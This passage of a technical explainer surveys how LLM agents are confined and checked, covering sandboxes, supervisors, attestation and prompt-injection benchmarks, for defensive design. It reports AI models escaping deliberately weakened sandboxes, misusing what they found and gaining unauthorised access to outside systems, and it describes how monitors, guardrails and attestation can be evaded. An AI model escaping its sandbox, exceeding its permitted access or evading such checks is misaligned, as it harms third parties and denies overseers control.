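| Settings in the user's own files | Nothing, if the agent can write there | One edit |
| Administrator-managed settings | The rules | Administrator rights, or a program that doesn't read the rules |
| Separate account for the monitor | The rules, the monitor and its records | Administrator rights, or a route to the resource that avoids the monitor |
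| Sandbox around the agent | Everything outside the permitted area | A flaw in the sandbox, or a permitted area that is too large |

On a personal computer, the user and the administrator are usually the same person. Zhang and colleagues write that their separation between the operator, who sets the rules, and the user, who gives the agent its tasks, does not apply there. The owner can restore part of that separation by keeping a separate administrator account and never running the agent under it.

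### Sharing an account on a supercomputer

Administrator rights are hard to get on a supercomputer, where hundreds of researchers share the machine and the facility decides what goes on it. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a system for such places that needs no administrator rights. Metere works for Enclawed, which sells part of the system. A gate checks every command an agent uses to try to start a calculation, and refuses any it cannot fully interpret. A small supervisor program then runs alongside each process of the calculation and can pause or end it.

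Because everything runs under the researcher's own account, Metere states several limits:

- The gate can insist on an approved program, but it does not protect that program's file. The facility has to install the file where the account cannot write.
- The agent's later commands can change files that a running calculation reads. On machines where a user's programs can reach each other's memory, they can change that too.
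- The account can stop the supervisor. The process then continues without permission. The rest of the system can detect this, but can no longer pause the process.

Running the supervisor under a separate account would put it out of the agent's reach, but the system was designed to work without the privileges this requires. For calculations with serious consequences, Metere advises facilities to run the job under an account the agent cannot use. A forged result is a greater danger than wasted computing time. A changed input file produces output in the normal format, so a reader cannot tell from it that anything is wrong.

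Metere also assumes that an intruder on the agent's machine defeats every control that exists only there. Permission to continue therefore comes from several coordinators, which can run on different machines. Each process holds a lease, a permission that runs out within seconds unless the coordinators renew it. With four coordinators, three have to agree, so one dishonest coordinator cannot keep a process running. The drawback is that losing two of the four coordinators stops legitimate work. When Metere stopped two during a calculation, all 16 processes paused 3.23 seconds later, and they resumed 1.32 seconds after the coordinators came back. The tests ran on a single machine, so they are weak evidence of how the system handles failures between real sites.

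### Counts, clocks and restarts

A host that nobody has attacked can still apply the limits wrongly. The finance department allowed 20 payments, and the payment service has to keep an accurate count through crashes and restarts. If it pays first and counts afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment uncounted. After ten such crashes, the agent could make 30 payments. If it counts first, a crash can leave a payment counted but never made, so the agent loses one of its 20 payments but never gets an extra one. AGATE counts first, deducting one use from a grant when it approves a call, before the tool runs.

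After a restart, the payment service may find a payment that it had started, with no record of whether the bank carried it out. Sending it again could pay the supplier twice. Agent libOS has a rule for such cases:

1. Before it sends a request, it records what it is about to do and reserves the authority to do it.
2. It sends the request and records the outcome.
3. If a crash comes before the outcome is known, it marks the action as unknown.
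4. After the restart it may ask the other side for a receipt, if that side supports this, but it does not repeat the request blindly.

The supplier may have to wait until somebody has looked into the matter. For payments of this size, that is better than paying twice.

Restoring a backup can also undo a limit. If an administrator restores the payment service on Thursday from Monday's copy, the count returns to zero and a grant that the department cancelled on Wednesday may work again. In Agent libOS, an agent that resumes from a saved copy gets only the authority that both the saved copy and the current records allow, so revocations made after the save still apply. The payment service could follow the same rule by storing its count and its list of cancelled grants outside the backup, or by keeping the higher count and the longer list when it restores.

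The grant ends on Friday, but anyone who can set the host's clock back can keep using it, so the agent's account must not have that right. Metere's system measures its short leases with a timer that only runs forward, rather than by the time of day. Each process counts from the moment it asked for renewal and subtracts a safety margin, so it stops slightly before the coordinators consider the lease over.

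### What capable models do when a barrier is weak

How much a weak barrier matters depends partly on whether models use the openings they find. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, studied this at Anthropic with Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of the scenarios, but they rarely misused what they found there. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that misuse here means a use that no reasonable reading of the scenario would permit. Exame gives the rates by model:

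| Model | Scenarios with misuse |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series | 0.6% to 1.6% |

Anthropic had already reported an improvement when it released Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). The rates in the table do not estimate how often misuse happens in ordinary use, because the scenarios were built to tempt the models, which ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. The models often suspected a test. Infobae reports that Sonnet 5.5 did so in 67% of scenarios, and that Anthropic cannot tell whether models stay within bounds because they suspect a test or both tendencies come from training. Anthropic credits part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says this does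 not fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2. An operator therefore can't be sure that the next model will behave as well.

When the models' instructions described the sandbox and set out six rules, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%. Attempts remained in about 2% of scenarios or less, according to Anthropic's figure quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Giving the models a way to report faults in the sandbox also reduced the attempts. Clear instructions take little effort to write and are evidently worth including, but they don't eliminate the attempts. Exame reports that Anthropic says in its documentation that model behaviour is not a security control. Anthropic also warns there that an agent may act on outside websites in ways the user did not request, including by trying another route when it is blocked.

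According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. One incident dated from January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The operators were wrong about their own host and passed the error on to the model, and a model has less reason to hold back when it is told that its environment is simulated.

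The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5. An instruction set the test's intended scope, but the network allowed much more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) reports that the model acted beyond that scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Other cases did less harm. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, and rates the incident low severity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found several sandbox configuration mistakes that models had exploited, none of which compromised an outside system. The company has since added software that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts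 a person.

Companies give better models more access, so better behaviour does not necessarily reduce the overall risk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown. By May 2026, Claude routinely had enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services, a level of access the company would have refused a year earlier. Someone therefore has to limit the damage with controls that the agent cannot change.

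### Checks beside the agent and checks at the resource

The main argument for checking on the agent's own machine is that the relevant facts are there. Zhang and colleagues describe a maintenance agent whose instructions say to copy a "deployment check" value, which is actually the server's password, from a local file into a public internet address record. The service that stores the record receives an ordinary update, so only a check that connects the update with the local file can catch the leak. Palumbo and colleagues give a customer-service case in which an airline's cancellation rules depend on the reason the customer gave in the conversation.

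Local checks are also fast. FORGE's median decision in the customer-service tests took less than a millisecond. Local checks can run while the network is down, and they keep information private, since the payment service doesn't have to read the clerk's mail to learn where an account number came from. For some actions, such as deleting files on the laptop, no outside service exists to run a check.

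But more context does not always lead to better decisions. AGATE refused at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and rewriting a parameter got past one of its data checks. All the context also comes from the machine that may be compromised. If an intruder controls the clerk's laptop, the local check can report that an account number came from the supplier list when the intruder supplied it.

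A check at the payment service still works after that intrusion because the agent cannot edit it from the laptop. It applies to the invoice agent, its sub-agents and a thief with a copied grant, and the service can count payments across all of them, which no single laptop can. However, the company might not control the check. If its bank offers no limit per supplier, the company has to enforce one elsewhere, and a gateway is the nearest substitute.

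A local check is enough when the resource is on the same machine and the company can undo a mistake, as with a draft report that has a backup the agent cannot reach. A check at the resource is enough when its limits cover everything the company cares about. The monthly rent, for example, is a fixed amount paid to one account, so the history of the request hardly matters. The company needs both checks when a harmful request can look exactly like a permitted one at the resource and nobody can easily reverse the result. This is true of supplier payments, because paying a forged invoice for 1,450 euros would be within every limit in the grant.

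The company should require a payment to pass both checks, so that the laptop's approval never replaces the payment service's own limits. Agent libOS likewise requires every condition to hold, so a person's approval cannot make up for a missing permission. If the service paid 10,000 euros just because the laptop had approved the invoice, anyone who controlled the laptop could get around the limit.

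With both checks in place, the laptop can stop a payment to an account number that came from an email, and the payment service can stop a payment above 2,000 euros. An intruder on the laptop can disable only the local check, and can then make only the payments that remain under the grant. The service would still receive approvals from the laptop, and they would not show that the local check had stopped working.

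## What remote attestation can prove about the machine

Remote attestation can give the payment service part of the evidence that the laptop's approvals lack. It is a signed statement, made by hardware or a platform, about which software a machine is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general scheme. In one example, a bank system refuses to deal with another machine unless it has evidence that the machine is in a good state.

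An attestation is useful only if the machine's ordinary software cannot alter the component that produces it. Many designs use a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a TEE can hide a computation from the cloud provider that hosts it and sign an attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted.

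### From a measurement to a key

Suppose the local check on the clerk's computer runs in a TEE, and the payment service accepts only approvals signed with a key that the finance system gives to that check. The finance system releases the key like this:

1. The company's engineers review the check program, build it and calculate its hash, or digest. They store this hash in the finance system as the expected value.
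2. When the computer loads the program, the TEE calculates the hash of what it is loading. This is the measurement.
3. The program creates a key pair and contacts the finance system, which replies with a fresh random number.
4. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement, the random number and the program's public key.
5. The finance system follows the signature's certificates up to the chip maker's key, checks the random number and compares the measurement with the expected value.
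6. If everything matches, it encrypts the approval key with the program's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

An intruder who changes the program also changes its hash, so the altered program never receives the approval key. The random number prevents the intruder from reusing old evidence. The public key in step 4 prevents the intruder from running the genuine program on one machine and using its evidence to obtain the approval key on another.

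In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the finance system reasons as follows:

1. ChipMakerKey ⇒ ChipMaker. This is a trust anchor.
2. ChipMakerKey says that AttestationKey speaks for the chip maker about what this chip has measured.
3. AttestationKey says "the program with hash m holds ProgramKey".
4. The reviewed program has hash m.
5. ProgramKey ⇒ the reviewed program, running on this chip.

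The engineers supply line 4, and it needs upkeep. Every update to the program produces a new hash, which the finance system has to add before it removes the old one, as in a key rotation. If the old hash stays on the list, an intruder can install last year's version, with a known flaw, and still pass.

RFC 9334 names the parties to this procedure, and one system can play several of the roles.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In the example |
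|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The clerk's computer |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected values | The engineers |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and produces a result | The finance system |
| Relying Party | Uses the result to make a decision | The finance system, when it releases the key |
| Owners of the Verifier and the Relying Party | Set the policies for both steps | The company's administrators |

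The Verifier here judges a machine, unlike the verifier that checks a grant, so "attestation verifier" is a clearer name. Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of a machine, from trust, which is a choice someone makes about it. The attestation verifier reports on the machine's trustworthiness, and the relying party decides whether to trust it.

Evidence about a whole computer needs several measurements. In RFC 9334's example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel before starting it. Each layer has to store its measurement of the next layer where that layer can't change it. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the chip maker has to vouch for it. If the measurements stop at the kernel, the evidence doesn't cover the company's check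 program. A security chip such as a TPM doesn't solve this by itself, because it only records the measurements that other components send it.

### A program that measures itself

A check program could calculate its own hash and report it. But an intruder who changes the program to approve every payment can also change it to always report the old hash. Signing the report doesn't help if the same machine holds the signing key.

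*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system for checking agents that work across organisations. Before an agent's model runs, ATI compares the model, the module and function name of the agent's pinned tool, and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with approved values. In a simulation with five agent models, these comparisons stopped every attempt to swap the model or alter the system prompt. An undefended system stopped none of the model swaps and 27% of the prompt changes. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the checks are "simple comparisons and hashes done in the same process, not signed reports". They see no use for a signature in the simulation because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement there.

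The software package Nguyen and Husain released sends signed reports between organisations, but the calling agent's own host produces them. They write that ATI can therefore detect unauthorised changes on a trustworthy host but not false reports from a compromised one. They have not built hardware attestation. The checks are still useful against mistakes, such as an administrator installing the wrong model, and against an attacker who can change an agent's settings but not the monitor. The tool comparison is weaker than the other two because a changed function can keep its old name.

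### A safety check that a developer might skip

Suppose the company rents its invoice agent from an outside developer, who promises to run a public fraud check on everything the agent does. The check costs money and slows the agent down, and the company cannot see whether the developer runs it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this threat. The fraud check is an example of a guardrail, a program that filters what an agent does or answers. The developer may skip the guardrail, alter it or configure it badly, and may also have good reason to keep the agent's prompts secret from an auditor.

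Their system runs on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE:

1. The developer puts the guardrail in an enclave, together with a public wrapper program that passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through it. Amazon's platform measures both as it loads them. Call the measurement m.
2. The developer then loads the private agent into the enclave as a secret input. The measurement does not cover it.
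3. A user sends a question x. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response r.
4. The wrapper calculates d = Hash(x, r). The platform signs a document that contains m and d, with a key whose certificates lead back to Amazon.
5. The user checks the signature, compares m with a hash calculated from the public source code, and recalculates d from the question and the answer.

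The user can do step 5 offline, in about 5 milliseconds, without seeing the agent's prompts. To test the implementation, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change. These results confirm that the parts fit together correctly, but they are little evidence of how the system would fare against a skilled attacker, since any working hash and signature check would catch these changes.

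In tests with OpenClaw agents running GPT-5.1, the system added an average delay of 34%, with individual steps taking 25% to 38% longer. A typical response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, mostly because traffic in and out of the enclave needs encryption and a network proxy. Producing the signed document added a tenth of a second. The hourly cost was 18.5 times as high, at 19.2 cents instead of 1.04 (about $140 a month instead of $7.60), because the enclave keeps its whole runtime in memory and needs a larger machine. The increase would be much smaller for a developer who already rents a machine of that size.

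Jin and colleagues warn that developers should not advertise the proof as proof of safety. The content filter they tested, Llama Guard 3, found only 54% of the unsafe examples, and the proof is still valid when the filter misses one. The guardrail's code has to be public so that users can recompute its hash, which means a dishonest developer can also study it and write an agent that gets past it. In their example, a financial news agent presents a valid proof and still gives false advice. The agent itself is not measured, and if it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, which cannot execute.

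The proof covers only what runs inside the enclave. In these experiments, the wrapper sent its text to Llama Guard 3 through an outside service. The proof therefore shows that the wrapper made the call, but not that the service ran the right model. Whoever verifies the proof has to decide whether to trust the service.

### When the machine changes after the measurement

A company may also want evidence about the payment service it uses. An OAuth token lets the invoice agent reach the service, but it doesn't show which program will handle the payment an hour later. By then the provider may have gone back to a version with a known flaw, or started routing requests through a proxy that it has not declared. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACLE-MCP*, call this the "post-authorization execution trust gap" and propose a check for each sensitive call to a remote MCP tool. It divides the work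 among four components:

- The agent's software sets the limits of the call, such as the tool, the account, the amount and any further services that may take part.
- An attestation verifier appraises evidence from the program that should handle the call, and signs a result with an expiry time.
- A separate lease issuer combines that result with the OAuth authorisation and the limits. It issues a lease, a short-lived grant tied to the caller's key, the appraised program and this one operation. The ordinary OAuth server keeps its usual job.
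- An Execution Gate on the provider's side stands directly in front of the tool and checks the lease immediately before the tool runs.

Before a tool runs, the gate checks the OAuth token, the lease's signature and expiry, and the caller's proof that it holds the right key. It then checks that the program about to run is the one that was appraised, that the appraisal is recent enough, that nobody has already used a single-use lease, and that the request is within the limits. If any check fails, the tool does not run. Low-risk reads can go through with OAuth alone if both sides' policies allow it.

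Ding and colleagues tested how recent an appraisal needs to be by changing the program's state after the appraisal and varying the maximum age that the gate would accept.

| Maximum age of the appraisal | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 100% |
| 500 milliseconds | 60% |
| 5 seconds | 0% |

The test used artificial delays, so the percentages would differ elsewhere, but the cause applies beyond the test. An appraisal covers only the machine's state when the hardware signed the evidence. If an intruder replaces the payment program a minute later, the old evidence still verifies. If a client collects evidence only when it connects, that evidence gives little assurance about a payment made hours later.

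In a separate test with 190 attacks, the full design blocked all of them. Without the freshness check, 20 got through, and without the check on the program, 30 did. The full design also raised the 95th-percentile response time for ordinary requests by 25.7%, from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds. Ding and colleagues wrote the attack scenarios themselves. They also simulated the attestation in the main experiments, so the response times leave out the time needed to obtain evidence from real hardware.

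The design depends on the agent's software to set the right limits, and on a trustworthy attestation verifier, lease issuer and gate. It also assumes that the tool can be reached only through the gate. The design protects the company if an intruder takes over the provider's payment program. It gives much less protection against a dishonest provider, because the provider or its platform operates the gate and could let requests around it.

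### Many agents in one protected machine

The examples so far protect a single check. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system designed to also protect the agents and the models they use on servers run by an untrusted operator. Omega uses AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolates and encrypts a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a real one with others), and Nvidia H100 graphics processors, which have a similar protection.

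Giving each agent its own protected virtual machine is slow and wasteful. One takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 per server. Omega instead puts many agents in one such machine and separates them with three of the processor's privilege levels:

- A small trusted monitor has the highest level and records the measurements of the software that loads after it.
- The platform has the middle level. It starts agents, checks each tool call and message against a policy, and keeps a log that shows any later tampering.
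- The agents and the model have the lowest level and cannot reach the memory of the other two.

Omega also splits the attestation into two parts. A user first checks the platform, including the graphics processor, and agrees on an encryption key with it. Each later result comes with a shorter report that covers only what is specific to the task, such as the model, the agent's policy, the user's input and the output. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output about 0.2. The first task therefore needs almost 26 seconds, but Omega can reuse most of that attestation, so a repeated task may need only the last 0.2 seconds.

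In tests with agents doing tasks on websites, Omega was 5% to 20% faster per step than separate protected machines. It was 7% slower on average than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, which are lighter and less isolated. The comparison leaves out the time needed to calculate measurements. The prototype also lacked the separation by privilege level that keeps a hijacked agent away from the policy engine, and Bodea and colleagues ran the evaluation without the measured start-up. They estimate that the separation would add at most 0.03% to the time.

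Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves according to its measurement once it has passed the check. They list attestation as the defence against a model with a hidden backdoor. Attestation detects a swap of the intended model for another one, but if the intended model already contains the backdoor, its measurement matches and it passes the check.

### What the measured program does next

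Attestation can use a program's hash to show that it is exactly the program the engineers reviewed, including any mistakes they overlooked. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) makes the same point about endorsed tools. The hash establishes that a tool is the endorsed one, but confidence in the tool depends on how carefully the endorser examined it.

They also distinguish programs whose behaviour follows from their code from agents whose behaviour does not. If the payment service runs a short program that compares an amount with 2,000 euros, the code determines what it will do with any invoice, so knowing the code is almost as good as knowing the behaviour. A language model's next step depends on what it has read, and a prompt injection can change its behaviour without changing its measurement or the identity that SPIRE issues. Attesting the program that enforces the limits,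 which can be small enough to review, is therefore a better use of the company's effort than attesting the agent.

Kurtz and Krawiecka speculate that a measurement could also include a fixed set of tools, so that another system could see that the agent has those tools and no others. They point out that tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together, for example when one reads private files and another sends email. They also describe an experiment in which two agents that were supposed to authenticate each other agreed to authenticate in only one direction, against their stated policy. They conclude that ordinary code outside the model has to decide when to require attestation.

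*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with behavioural attestation. Its system, AEGIS, is for agents on supercomputers. A program on each machine records the files an agent opens, the addresses it contacts and the programs it starts. The program signs a report every second, and a central service compares the report with a list of what the agent's task allows. AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack tested, in all three trials of each, about half a second after they began.

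This is closer to a signed activity log than to a measurement of software, and its weaknesses differ. The service detects only what the list forbids, so an overly permissive list can let an attack go undetected. AEGIS also reacts only after data has left the machine, and in the tests between 50 and 519 bytes had left by then. That is a small part of a large dataset, but a payment order fits easily into 519 bytes, so the invoice agent would still need a check that runs before the payment.

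### Who can reach the hardware

In step 5 of the key release, the finance system accepted the hardware's statement because the statement's certificates traced back to the chip maker. The statement is also signed, so the five assumptions apply to it too.

| Assumption | What the finance system now takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Right issuer | The last key in the chain belongs to the chip maker or cloud provider, which vouches only for genuine hardware |
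| Exclusive key | Nobody can sign evidence outside genuine hardware |
| Current key | The finance system has heard about machines whose evidence is no longer acceptable |
| Faithful grant | The expected hash belongs to a program that does what the company wants |
| Sound host | The chip measures and isolates programs correctly |

Companies usually have better reasons to believe these things about a large chip maker than about a clerk's laptop, but few ways to check them. Jin and colleagues argue that relying on Amazon adds no new party to trust, because the developer already uses Amazon's servers. That is true for the developer, but a user of the agent may never have chosen Amazon and still has to trust its claims.

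The chips have had flaws. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated one of SEV-SNP's protections using software alone. It also records that in February 2025 Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. An attacker could use this flaw to load malicious microcode, which would undermine every measurement that depends on it.

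Three attacks published in 2025 relied on physical access to the server. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected an older generation of its server processors with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail followed weeks later and extended the approach to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. SecurityWeek reports that it therefore affects the latest protections from both Intel and AMD. The attacker also needs control of the operating system and a device that costs less than 1,000 dollars to build. An earlier estimate for such equipment was about 170,000 dollars, and companies that relied on TEEs had often argued that these attacks were feasible only in a well-equipped laboratory.

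In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel's system still rated as trusted. With such a key they could sign evidence for software that ran without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors while running work outside the protected area, and extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's hardware. In the invoice example, a thief with a stolen attestation key could send the finance system false evidence that the reviewed check was running on genuine hardware, and collect the approval key. The thief would not need to touch the company's computers, as long as the finance system accepted evidence from that type of processor.

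Intel and AMD both responded to the research on 28 October 2025. Intel said it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot fix the weakness in current processors, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

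The vendors' position is reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre, where the customer relies on the operator to keep strangers out. It fails when the customer uses attestation to avoid relying on the operator. Chuang and colleagues found this in blockchain networks that let anyone add a machine if its attestation looks right. The owner of such a machine can open it, yet the attestation is supposed to keep that owner honest. The developer in Proof-of-Guardrail would find it harder to cheat, because the enclave runs in an Amazon data centre.

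Some blockchain projects now check that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept only particular processors whose location they know. The company could do the same by moving its account-number check from the clerk's computer to a cloud server and accepting evidence only from there. It would then have to trust the cloud provider to report the server's location truthfully and to control who can open it.

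## What tests and proofs of a permission system establish

Designers of permission systems usually support their work with tests, in which attackers try to get an unauthorised action past the check, or with mathematical proofs that no such action can pass. Most of this evidence depends on the five assumptions, so it shows how well the check works when they hold. A typical test starts with the right issuer's key already installed, a signing key that nobody has stolen and a working host, and a proof includes such conditions among its premises.

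### How AgentCap decides

AgentCap, the layer that issues a fresh signed token for each tool call, is a useful case because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list what they trust and test the system on public benchmarks. A wrapper passes every call that the agent proposes to a policy engine. The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

1. The system has not shut the agent out for earlier misbehaviour.
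2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have support from a trusted source.
4. The policy allows the purpose that the agent declares.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens for every step that has to come first.
7. The new token does not complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

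The model itself declares the purpose in condition 4, so the declaration is not evidence of good intentions. It only stops the agent from using a token for a purpose other than the one it was issued for.

The trust score starts at 0.8. Each anomaly, including a refused call, multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap to 1. After three anomalies in a row the score is 0.274, and the system shuts the agent out. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so at the default settings a single refusal would block payments until the agent had completed 79 normal actions. An invoice agent that makes 20 payments a week would probably need less strict settings.

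Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao trust the policy engine, the wrapper, the gateway, the signing keys and the connections between them. They assume that an attacker cannot forge a signature or reach a tool without going through the wrapper. The operator also has to write a correct policy and label the right sources as trusted.

### What the benchmarks measured

The AgentDojo benchmark contains 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 949 attack cases, in which the material the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction. The InjecAgent benchmark has 1,054 attack cases that aim to cause direct harm or steal data. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran both benchmarks with two older OpenAI models.

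| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with AgentCap | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 45.63% | 5.09% | 33.23% | 0.00% |
| AgentDojo: user's task completed under attack | 73.61% | 74.88% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent: attacks that succeeded | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.95% | 0.00% |
| InjecAgent: user's task completed under attack | 74.10% | 62.24% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

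AgentCap also reduced useful work somewhat when nobody was attacking. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed three fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks and GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer. On InjecAgent, the drops were 11.7 and 5.9 percentage points, respectively. Some refusals are by design, because AgentCap rejects a call if a required earlier step is missing or if no trusted source supports a protected argument.

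The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o fall into three groups. Some only had to make the agent write a certain text, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect. The rest passed a protected value through a field the policy had not labelled as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao call the last two groups policy gaps. In both, the check worked as designed, but the policy did not match what its author intended.

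Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a model writes rules for the agent's tool calls while the task runs. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 76 of the 97 ordinary tasks under AgentCap and 66 under Progent, and fewer attacks succeeded under AgentCap. The comparison favours AgentCap because the researchers wrote its policies by hand from the benchmark's own tool and task descriptions, although they froze them before the runs. The loss in completed tasks under Progent also varies with the model. It was 13 tasks here, but *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of at most 7 percentage points, and *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports none when Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wrote the rules. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, so their figures don't show how much the results vary between runs.

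### How to read a result of zero

No attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 with AgentCap in 949 cases, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of roughly 3/n, or about 0.3% for 949 cases. An attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts might therefore still succeed about three times.

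The cases are not independent, however, because AgentDojo pairs each ordinary task with several attacks and AgentCap applies one policy to each of the four areas. A single mistake in a policy affects every test that depends on it, so counting each test separately makes the result look more precise than it is. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem when measuring other defences on AgentDojo, and therefore treat the task as the unit of analysis. If all the attacks on a task succeeded or failed together, AgentCap's result would amount to 97 observations, and the upper bound would be 3%, ten times as high.

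Any such bound applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark. AgentDojo's standard attack uses fixed wording, and Ma and colleagues built a program that rewrites it after each failure. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the attacks succeeded after at most six rounds of rewriting per target.

A low attack success rate can also come from the model instead of the defence. Ma and colleagues found that only 0.3% of the fixed attacks worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence at all. AgentCap clearly helped GPT-5.4, since a third of the attacks worked on that model without it. But the policy gaps found with GPT-4o did not depend on the model. The gateway gives the same answer to the same call whichever model proposes it, so GPT-5.4 probably did not make the calls that would have got through.

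Ajar, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, looks for such openings. It presents a defence with tool calls that a task does not need and records which ones the defence would allow, whether or not any agent would propose them. One AgentDojo task is to raise a rent payment to 1,200. Progent allowed that payment, but it also allowed payments of 12,000, 0 and 0.01. Across all 97 tasks, with Sonnet 5 writing its rules, Progent left open 10.3% of the unneeded calls, weighted by the harm each could do, and would have let through 34 of 609 attacks. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of Ajar's labels for which calls a task needs, and the rest follow from the researchers' rules. Sharma and colleagues did not test AgentCap.

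Some results of zero, such as Sambrook and Sovio's for substituted documents or the authorisation broker's for malformed tokens, only confirm that the code does what its design implies and are not statistical.

None of the 2,003 attacked cases in AgentDojo and InjecAgent targets the signing key, the gateway or the host. For the company, the chance of a loss over a year satisfies

P(loss) ≤ P(an assumption fails) + P(an attack succeeds while all five hold)

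The benchmarks provide evidence only about the second term. If the company puts the chance of a stolen key at 1% a year, this bound cannot fall below 1%, however well the permission check performs.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof can cover cases that no test tries. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language and a program that enforces it. Its proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Gao also worked on AgentCap.

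Agenra deals with permissions that an agent uses up. Widening one of these can both block a legitimate payment and allow an unwanted one. Suppose the invoice grant has two entries, and the payment service always charges a payment to the first entry that fits. The first entry allows one payment to the packaging supplier, and the second allows one to the cleaning firm. Someone then widens the first entry to cover either company. If the agent pays the cleaning firm first, that payment uses up the first entry. The packaging supplier's invoice then fails, and the agent can pay the cleaning firm again.

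The main proofs in Lean establish the following, provided that their premises hold:

- If a change to the permissions passes Agenra's check, every sequence of calls that the old permissions allowed still works.
- If a rule says that an argument must come from a certain operation, the program accepts only a value that it has recorded as coming from there.
- If a reviewer approves one exact call, the program uses up the approval before the tool runs, so the approval cannot cover a second call even if the tool fails.

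A change that gets the first result can still be unsafe. For example, raising an agent's email limit from one to two keeps every old sequence working but also permits a second email. In a test with 51 changes that the researchers wrote themselves, the check certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that broke one.

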